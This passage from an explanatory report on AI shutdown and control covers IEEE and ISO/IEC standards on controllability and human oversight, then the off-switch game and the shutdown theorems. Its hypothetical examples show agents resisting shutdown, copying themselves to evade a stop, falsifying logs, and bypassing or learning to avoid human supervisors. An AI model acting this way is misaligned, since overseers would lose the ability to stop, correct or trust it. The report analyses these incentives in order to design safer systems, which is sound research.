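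### The extension on anomalous behaviour

IEEE approved a first extension of the standard, P7009.1, on 12 November 2024. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), the extension will define capabilities that provide a basis for intervening when a system in operation behaves anomalously. The operator would build these capabilities into its safety management system, its standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks. This brings the project closer to the practical work of stopping a system, though the description does not specify whether a person or a machine intervenes.

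By January 2025 the working group was using the *7009X Evidence Base* (2025) to develop the extension. Its search terms for the new material include "near miss", "root cause analysis", "alert" and "learn from incident". For drones, this would mean investigating one that turned back three times in a week for no visible reason, even though it landed safely each time. In June 2026 Farrell and colleagues' workshop report still listed P7009.1 as forthcoming.

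## The ISO/IEC standards for AI systems: controllability, management and functional safety

The fail-safe mechanisms in IEEE 7009 act when something breaks, even if nobody gives a command. ISO and IEC have paid more attention to commands from outside the system and to the organisations that run it. The closest they have come to a standard for a kill switch is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as TS 8200. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the definitions and the basic concept, but only the headings of the clauses on requirements, levels of controllability and testing.

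### What makes an AI system controllable

TS 8200 takes its central definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary the two bodies published in 2022. Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human "or another external agent", so it can also be software. In the file-deleting example, the technician and the monitor that suspends the harness automatically are both controllers. The stranger who obtained an agent's administrative privileges by copying its owner's display name was not a controller, since nobody had authorised him. The definition does not specify how a system should check authorisation.

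Under the same vocabulary, an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC therefore treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI task and one that makes the first controllable. This resembles the division between a model and its harness, and it fits Perez's view that a stop should rest on controls the agent cannot alter. But the description does not guarantee that the agent cannot alter them, since a harness could match it even if the agent held the harness's administrator password.

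To be controllable, a system has to show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and has to accept and execute the controller's instructions. An agent that deletes fifty customer records a second but reports its activity once an hour fails the first condition. If its harness passes the word "stop" to the model as more text, it may fail the second. People who ask for a kill switch usually have the second condition in mind, but the first can matter as much, because slow detection can lead to more deleted records than a slow switch.

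The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 treats "user controllability" as part of usability and emphasizes the interface, while TS 8200 deals mainly with the functions behind it. A large red button on the technician's screen would improve user controllability even if the programmers had never connected it to the harness.

### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC describes a running system by its states, stages of operation that people can recognise from internal parameters or outward behaviour. The right-hand column applies the terms to the file-deleting agent.

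| State | Meaning in TS 8200 | In the file example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control | The agent is idle and has no deletions queued |
| Unsafe | Any state that is not safe | The agent is deleting customer records |
| Uncertain | A kind of unsafe state | The log has gone silent and nobody knows what the agent is doing |
| Out of control | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions | The link to the harness is down while the deletions continue |

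Under these strict definitions, an agent that someone has switched off is still not in a safe state if it has scheduled a deletion for midnight, because its present state leads to an unwanted consequence. The definitions also count uncertain states as unsafe, which supports the use of a dead man's switch. A company that followed them closely would act whenever the log stopped recording.

Safety is also distinct from stability, which in TS 8200 means that a system's parameters stay constant within a set tolerance. An agent that steadily deletes fifty records a second is stable, so a monitor that detects only sudden changes would miss it. The agent may be operating as specified, if the mistake was in the path the company gave it.

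Designers should choose states that are meaningful for the system's work, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified people through logs or debugging tools, and can be entered through defined operations. This is easy for a robot with a few operating modes but much harder for a language-model agent, because the same delete command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. The harness can still have a few simple states that engineers can test before deployment, such as running, paused and cut off from its credentials. These states describe what the agent can do, but a person or a monitor still has to judge whether it is doing harm.

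TS 8200 also defines two terms from database engineering that bear on when a stop is safe. An atomic operation is one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform, and a transaction is a set of related operations with this all-or-nothing property. If the company's database handles the agent's changes as transactions, a stop halfway through a change leaves the records as they were before the change. The technician can then press the button without thinking about half-finished work in the database, much as ISO 13850 intends for machines, but the database cannot undo an email that the agent has already sent.

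### Handing control from one controller to another

A controller acts through control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The control points available for a particular purpose form a "span of control". The night-shift technician's span might include the command that pauses the harness but not the one that revokes its credentials.

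In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer does not itself change what the system is doing. A technician who has just taken over from the automatic monitor can stop the agent but has not yet done so.

ISO/IEC counts the time, space, energy and materials that people spend on control as part of its cost, together with any effects on the surroundings. Suppose the technician needs 20 seconds to log in, 40 seconds to read the agent's state and 5 seconds to confirm the transfer. If the agent keeps deleting fifty records a second, the handover costs

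50 × (20 + 40 + 5) = 3,250 records.

If the monitor instead suspends the harness one second after the alarm and then hands over control, the company loses 50 records and a little over a minute of the agent's work. It is therefore better to halt the system before transferring control, as long as the system can reach a safe state without help.

A self-driving car on a motorway may be unable to reach such a state, so the driver has to take over while the car is moving. ISO/IEC warns that uncertainty can arise on both sides of a transfer of control. In this case, the car may have no reliable sign that the driver is ready, and the driver may not know which manoeuvre the car has begun.

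TS 8200's introduction describes a handover as ideally taking place within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity, but gives no figures. ISO/IEC's original proposal was firmer. It stated that a transfer "should be easily executable" within such limits and that designers should consider the exact points where it has to be possible. In the published introduction, designers "can" consider those points. Standards writers use "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. An introduction contains no requirements, so the change is weak evidence about the clauses that do. But a customer who needs the agent to halt within ten seconds would do well to write that limit into the contract.

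### A conventional safety function around an AI component

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems, such as a light curtain that stops a robot, working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers the use of AI inside a protective function, the use of conventional protective functions for equipment that an AI system controls, and the use of AI to develop protective functions. The second arrangement is the most useful for a kill switch because the stop does not depend on the AI.

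Suppose an AI system adjusts the burners of an industrial furnace to save fuel. A separate temperature sensor closes the gas valve at 900 degrees, regardless of the AI system's commands. Engineers cannot check every possible output of the AI system, but they can heat the sensor and see whether the valve closes. They can also replace the AI model without redesigning the cut-off, provided the furnace and its safe temperature stay the same.

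The equivalent for the file-deleting agent would be a small program in front of the database that refuses more than a hundred deletions an hour. Such a limit works only as well as the quantity it limits reflects the danger. Temperature is a direct measure of overheating, but the number of deletions is a poor measure of harm, which depends on which records are deleted. The program would still let the agent delete the first hundred customer records. It also wouldn't stop deletions that reach the database by another route.

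Engineers can take methods from TR 5469, but a technical report contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it could with ISO 13850.

### What a management certificate shows

"Control" has another meaning in management standards. ISO/IEC notes that its guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, uses the word for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. A policy that requires a manager to approve each new agent is a control in this sense, but it does not stop an agent that is already running.

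ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is the main management standard for AI. It sets requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies to organisations of any size, in any sector, that provide or use products containing AI. European standards bodies have since adopted it as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

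One objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that it imposes no binding duty to build a stop, so a company can obtain a certificate without showing that its systems stop. The company with the file-deleting agent might present an auditor with a risk register, minutes of its annual review and an incident procedure that names the head of infrastructure as the person who takes agents offline. All of this could be in order while the only stop command goes to the agent's chat window, where the model may not act on it.

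The defence of the standard is that it serves another purpose. A company may run hundreds of AI systems and change them every week. An auditor who visits once a year could not vouch for each one, but could examine whether the company assesses risks, gives people authority and corrects its mistakes. These practices also matter for stopping a system. For example, under a management system the company could give the night-shift technician authority to act alone, which would save far more records than a faster switch.

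This defence succeeds as long as nobody treats the certificate as a test of the product. A company could also combine certification with testing by making a quarterly stop test part of its management system, with a time limit and a written result for each agent. The auditor would then have evidence that the test took place, and customers could ask for the results. But legislation seldom requires companies to do this. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system.

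The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality management standard for the EU's AI Act, *prEN 18286* (2025), rather than relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. An annex relates the draft to the ISO/IEC standard. According to the draft's introduction, the Act regulates AI through the EU's product safety system. A provider is therefore responsible for the particular system it sells as well as for its own procedures.

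### Standards for human oversight, still in draft

ISO/IEC regards controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and it is now writing guidance on oversight. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. It became a draft international standard in November 2025, and ISO/IEC took public comments in Germany until 16 February 2026. A newer project, *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* (2026), was registered in June and is further from completion.

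The European work has more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to support the AI Act at the European Commission's request. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a provider that follows such a standard gains a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Authorities then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards could specify in technical detail what the Act's short rule on stop buttons requires.

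CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* originally covered human oversight along with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in the German standards institute DIN's edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that the subject is now treated much more specifically. The draft divides oversight into review after the event, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It sets requirements for four functions that let a "designated person" intervene: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. Reversal would include restoring deleted records, which an ordinary stop button does not do.

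Another clause covers the time available to react, and a further one covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The file-deleting agent is such a case, because at full speed it deletes hundreds of records before anyone can read an alert. The draft also includes testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the dilemma this creates for designers. Heavy reliance on automation can lead people to trust it blindly, but a system that needs constant manual intervention loses much of its efficiency.

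The European standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, which left less than three months of the year to revise and approve it. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own recommendations, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), for use until the standards are ready. Providers have some time, as the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated this October.

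The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Even the oversight draft costs 105.20 euros. Openness matters to the public because technical committees may in effect decide how quickly a person must be able to stop a high-risk system.

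### How the IEEE and ISO/IEC approaches differ

The IEEE and ISO/IEC standards start from different situations. The table compares IEEE's fail-safe standard with the ISO/IEC document that comes closest to providing for a stop and the one that comes closest to providing for a certificate.

| | IEEE 7009-2024 | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | Methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms | A framework for observing a system, intervening in it and transferring control | Requirements for an organisation's management system |
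| Who must act | Designers in advance; the mechanism responds to the failure | A controller, either a person or another external agent | The organisation and its managers |
| Whether anyone can test compliance | The published scope no longer promises a scale from weak to strong | It has a clause on verification and validation, with sample documentation | Auditors can check the management system, which is no test of a stop |
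| Whether it considers resistance | The published abstract and scope do not mention it | The definitions cover systems that cannot follow instructions | The organisation's own risk assessment has to raise it |

Controllability and fail-safe mechanisms suit different faults. A drone that has lost its radio link is no longer controllable in the ISO/IEC sense, because it can't receive instructions, so only a fail-safe mechanism can help. Nothing in the file-deleting agent has broken, so a fail-safe mechanism may never trigger, and the company needs a controller who can see the deletions and halt them. A drone that carries parcels over a city needs both.

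TS 8200 offers the better basis for a test. Its contents include functional and non-functional testing and retrospective validation, which suggests that a company could also check a system already in use. For the file-deleting agent, a useful test would issue the stop at random moments during realistic work, because a single successful stop of an idle agent would prove very little. The test would also measure the time from the stop to the last deletion and check that no helper or scheduled job continued.

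Even a thorough test is less reliable if the agent can tell it is being tested. ISO/IEC lists communication interruption, resource limitation, security and "system defection" among the causes of an out-of-control state. The last phrase may just be an awkward way of saying that a part is defective. Either way, the definition applies to a system that *cannot* listen for instructions or execute them. It does not describe an agent that receives the stop command and can carry it out, but first starts a copy of itself on another server.

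Such an agent would still fail the second condition for controllability because it does not accept the instruction, so TS 8200 correctly classifies it as uncontrollable. This is difficult to find out in time, because an agent that accepted every stop in testing might refuse one in service. If the agent also writes its own log, the state it shows the controller may be false.

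## The off-switch game: when a machine gains by letting people switch it off

A test can show that an agent stops when told to, but an agent that can avoid being stopped also needs a reason not to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small mathematical model to look for such a reason. They found that a machine does better on average by letting a person switch it off if it aims at whatever that person wants and is unsure what that is. Later authors have mostly tested the result by dropping its assumptions one at a time.

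### The game and its solution

The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the action goes ahead, both players receive U, the action's value to the person. Otherwise, both receive 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for the possible values of U. It chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

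Suppose the file-clearing agent finds a folder of old reports and has no record of whether the company still needs them. Deleting the folder is worth +10 to the company if nobody needs the reports and −20 if somebody does. The agent estimates a 0.8 probability that nobody needs them. The technician on duty knows whether anybody does.

| The agent's choice | Nobody needs the reports (0.8) | Somebody needs them (0.2) | Expected value |
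|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the technician | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best here, and the reason is general. A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the payoff from waiting is the larger of U and 0. Its expected value is

E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to a positive U and some to a negative one. The advantage of waiting over acting at once equals the expected harm that the person prevents, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example.

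Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, sums up the usual reason for an agent to resist shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, however, a stop from the technician is evidence that the deletion would have been a mistake. A faulty switch that halted half of all deletions at random, regardless of U, would provide no such evidence. Leaving it in place would be worth only 2, and the agent would do better to bypass it.

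### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the technician gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not anybody needs the reports. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This drops below 4, the value of deleting at once, when e exceeds one third, so an agent that chose by expected value would bypass a technician who was wrong more than a third of the time. Needless stops account for 8 of the 12 points and missed stops for the other 4. A technician who approves everything leaves the agent with 4, the same as it would get by acting alone, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button unless its supervisor stops useful work.

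Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They also give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

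When people make mistakes, an agent that obeys them can serve them worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent that acts on a person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally. Anyone who wants an off switch that works every time has to accept that it will sometimes stop an agent that was right.

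### What the result assumes

The agent has to be uncertain. If it is sure that nobody needs the reports, deleting them is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e). It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect technician, and loses whenever the technician may err. Near-certainty has almost the same effect:

| Agent's confidence that nobody needs the reports | Delete at once | Wait for a perfect technician | Error rate above which the agent bypasses the technician |
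|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The agent also has to share the person's aim. If its designers reward it for freeing disk space, it gets +10 for deleting the folder whether or not anybody needs the reports, so it behaves like the agent in the bottom row. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result assumes an AI that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. This is the most demanding assumption, because a company that could reliably give its agents this aim would have much less need of a kill switch.

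The result assumes that waiting costs nothing. In the example, the agent stops asking once a question costs the company more than 4 in delay and staff time. If the agent is 99% confident, a cost of 0.2 is enough to make it stop asking, and an agent with thousands of folders to clear would reach that point quickly.

The game lasts one round, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that an agent that is off also loses the chance to learn and act later. Suppose a stop forfeits later work worth 10 to the company, while the agent keeps that work if it deletes the folder, rightly or wrongly. Deleting at once is now worth 14 and waiting is worth 16 − 18e, so the error rate above which the agent bypasses the technician falls from one third to one ninth. A pause that lets the agent resume other work after a short check would avoid most of this loss, so such an agent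 has less reason to evade a pause than a permanent shutdown.

### When the person and the agent see different things

The technician also has to know enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that when each player sees something the other doesn't, the agent may do best by acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational and the other assumptions still hold.

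The main example involves deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. An AI assistant gets code to delete the files and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

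| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern and refuse it when it would crash. Legacy code yields +3 or −1, depending on the version, and the overall expected payoff rises to 7/4.

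Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of the game with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. When she sees the whole number, it does best by running type A without asking. Her decisions then suit type B, so she would block type A on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 1.1, where it fails.

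Garber and colleagues also proved that an agent loses nothing by always asking if the person knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows. An agent that has read every file on the servers is close to the second case, at least for questions the files can answer.

Full reporting removes the problem. If the assistant in the first example could say "legacy" or "modern" before asking, the person would allow exactly the two useful combinations, and the expected payoff would be 2, more than the assistant can achieve by acting alone. But partial reporting can make the assistant less likely to ask. In some games, adding one possible message means that an assistant that always asked will almost never ask. The ISO/IEC requirement that a system show its state to its controller therefore affects the agent's incentives as well as how quickly it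 can be stopped. A technician who receives only a summary may know too little for the agent to gain by asking.

In this model, acting without permission raises the payoff of both the person and the agent. Garber and colleagues argue that it may still be harmful, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. A company might accept a slightly worse result to keep the final say over its own servers, and an agent whose payoff function omitted that preference would ignore it.

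### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not defer to people even if it is uncertain about their preferences. One reason is that it might not value information. The game relies on a theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own reasoning, and an agent that does so sometimes does best to refuse free information.

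Designers could respond by not building agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth considers this reply but notes that many people are cautious in this way themselves and may want their agents to be too. Even so, this part of the argument depends on designs that may never be common.

Neth's other reason, that people send misleading signals, is hard to dispute. Suppose an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. Designers could try to make Rob ignore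 these possibilities, but an agent with a false picture of human psychology would do badly at many tasks.

This case also shows the difference between learning from a person and deferring to them. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by receiving Alice's answer if it may book the hotel anyway. The expected value falls only if Rob must obey her. An agent could therefore use the information in every message from the technician and still carry on after being told to stop.

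Neth accepts that Rob is right to book the hotel, since Alice probably wants it, if Rob's prior (the probabilities it starts from) is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

The folder of reports shows how much can depend on the agent's prior. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that nobody needs a given folder, when in fact half of such folders are needed, and the technician errs 5% of the time. By the agent's figures, any error rate above 2% justifies deleting without asking, so its mistaken prior leads it to bypass the technician who was there to correct that mistake. Deleting without asking is actually worth −5 per folder, while waiting would have been worth 4.25.

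According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ryan Carey used a similar argument to conclude that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions. For example, it could depend on one small, verified module working correctly instead of on a whole prior or reward function being correct. For the file-clearing agent, that module could be a harness that the agent cannot change. The game lets the robot bypass the person, and a secure harness removes that option, however confident the agent is.

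### Can a machine stay uncertain?

Russell's wider proposal, in *If We Succeed* (2022), is that machines should pursue whatever people want instead of fixed objectives, because designers cannot specify human objectives completely and correctly. Machines should learn what people want from human behaviour, including commands and requests. One of the principles he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is that the machine is "initially uncertain" about human preferences.

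The word "initially" raises an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that keeps learning from people will eventually have little left to learn, and then no reason to let them stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as MIRI's reply to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Russell answers in *Scientific American* that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty".

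That is probably true, but uncertainty alone is not enough. The agent in the table is still uncertain at 99.9% confidence, yet it bypasses any technician who errs more than twice in a thousand decisions. It needs enough uncertainty to outweigh human error and the drawbacks of asking.

The person must also be able to resolve the agent's uncertainty. Russell notes that an agent can average over any uncertainty about which it can get no further evidence, and then act as if it had a fixed goal. If nobody at the company remembers what the reports were for, an agent that is 90% confident treats the deletion as worth 7. And the agent must have no other way to get the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

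Designers could try to keep an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful. The loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from. If an agent asked about every folder, the company using it would soon be tempted to disable the questions.

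A wrong prior is harder to deal with, because more evidence doesn't help if the prior rules out the truth. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about which colour they prefer. It is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but it would interpret an attempted shutdown as at most a complaint about the colour.

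Russell's approach is more convincing for an agent whose picture of people is roughly right. Such an agent would often have good reason to ask, because it keeps facing new decisions on which people know more than it does and because, as Russell stresses, human preferences change, so what it has learned can go out of date. If it became nearly certain, it would usually be correct, and bypassing a mistaken technician would do less harm. But people want a kill switch mainly for agents whose designers got something wrong, and those agents have the least dependable incentive to allow shutdown.

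Some researchers therefore look for designs in which an agent accepts shutdown whether or not it is uncertain about the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate safety objectives to a version of the game with partial information, and Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves theorems about why such agents are hard to design. All of this work treats an AI agent as following a decision rule. Neth points out that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule, so experiments are needed to find out how these models respond to a stop.

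## The shutdown problem: theorems and proposed designs

An agent that accepts shutdown only while it is unsure what people want is a weak basis for a kill switch. Thornley's stricter requirement is an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Designing such an agent is called the shutdown problem.

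The shutdown problem would be trivial if the agent did not have to be competent. An agent that does nothing is easy to stop, but developers would rather build a useful one that resists shutdown. The agent also must not cause its shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent that keeps getting itself switched off gets no work done. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also required that the agent not deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair broken safety measures, and that it preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

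The shutdown problem doesn't arise for some systems. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it, so only people determine whether it shuts down.

### Three theorems

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. For example, if the file-clearing agent expected to free 10 gigabytes by staying on but 4 if someone pressed the button, it would try to prevent the press.

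| Action | Probability of a press | Expected gigabytes freed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Cause | 90% | 4.6 |

The proof assumes six conditions. The agent thinks at least one step ahead. Its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and they do not change when other options appear. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, and shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it. It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

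This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that lacking a preference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Complete preferences mean that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If two outcomes are tied, improving either one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer. That gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 pairs. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will therefore often have a reason to influence the button.

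In practice, tampering takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will spend them anyway. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and considers a day without discoveries no better than a day switched off. Then it must also be willing to give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. The table gives the same example for agents that give different weights to tomorrow's facts.

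| Value of a fact tomorrow, in facts today | Most it would give up today to stay on and discover 101 facts tomorrow | Facts tomorrow that would justify giving up 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | More than 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | More than 200 |
| 0.9 | 90 | More than 111 |
| 1 | 100 | More than 100 |

The least patient agent will give up little to stay on, but it also turns down most investments that take a day to produce a return. Developers who want an agent to carry out long projects need one as patient as those in the lower rows. Thornley concludes that impatience helps only if people can ensure that the agent would have to give up more to manipulate the button than it is willing to. One way to increase what it would have to give up is to put the button in a harness that it cannot alter.

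Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the aversion was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button may still hide its mistakes, argue misleadingly against a shutdown or build a decoy button. After deployment, it may also meet an opportunity that outweighs its aversion, even if the aversion was strong enough in training.

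Thorstad objects that nobody in the first theorem's setting has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat what it finds on the pavement and still drop it when told to. As in the off-switch game, the agent can take a request to shut down as a warning, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to comply simply because it was asked. The theorem does not show that such an agent would resist.

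This weakens the case for expecting resistance, but only for agents that respond to requests in one of these ways. Thorstad's argument is also about existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, which even a badly flawed agent might have reason to avoid. Deleting customer records is far less serious, so an agent that would never risk extinction might still finish its deletions before stopping.

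### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function, the formula that assigns a value to each outcome. The term varies so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing. If the file-clearing agent expects 10 from continuing and 4 from a shutdown, the correction is 6. If it then finds a large folder and continuing becomes worth 15, the correction rises to 11. The value of a shutdown therefore depends on the agent's other options, which violates the condition that other options make no difference.

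The design assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function and that the correction is exact. If the correction is too small by one unit of utility, the agent gains by staying on. Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found various ways such agents fail to be shutdownable. Even a perfectly indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button or preserve a working one. If the script that carries the stop command is in a folder the agent is clearing, the agent loses nothing by deleting the script and gains a little disk space.

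*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a newer method, which trains the agent to act as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept a request once someone makes it. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent requests. The method works with any goal, and an extension covers new agents that the first one creates. But an agent trained this way may fail to prepare for a shutdown, for instance by starting a long database change a minute before one is due. The method relies on the original goal to ensure that shutdown does no harm and that people know enough to request it.

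### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions because they cost it reward. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning rules prevent this. Q-learning qualifies, and so does a modified version of SARSA, another standard rule. Both rules keep an estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow each action in each state, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

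Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state)

SARSA: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

Suppose an agent gives later rewards full weight (γ = 1) and can clear either server A, which is worth 10, or server B, which is worth 7. A technician who watches only server A halts the agent there half the time, which leaves it with 0. SARSA averages the interrupted and uninterrupted runs and values server A at 5, so the agent learns to work on server B, where nobody is watching. Q-learning still values server A at 10 because it updates using the best available action, whether or not the technician allowed it. A modified SARSA updates using the action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the technician forced on it.

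The agent must still complete enough uninterrupted runs to learn what server A is worth. The rule also only prevents the agent from learning from the interruptions themselves. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings could work out that the technician reduces its reward without ever being interrupted. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly points out that the approach defines a corrigible policy (a way of acting) but does not change the reward function. A different learning rule might therefore turn the same rewards into a policy that avoids interruptions.

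This matters for language models because developers usually fine-tune them with methods that, like SARSA, learn from what the model actually did. To get the same protection, developers would have to exclude interrupted runs from the training data or correct for them.

### Preferences that do not compare long and short runs

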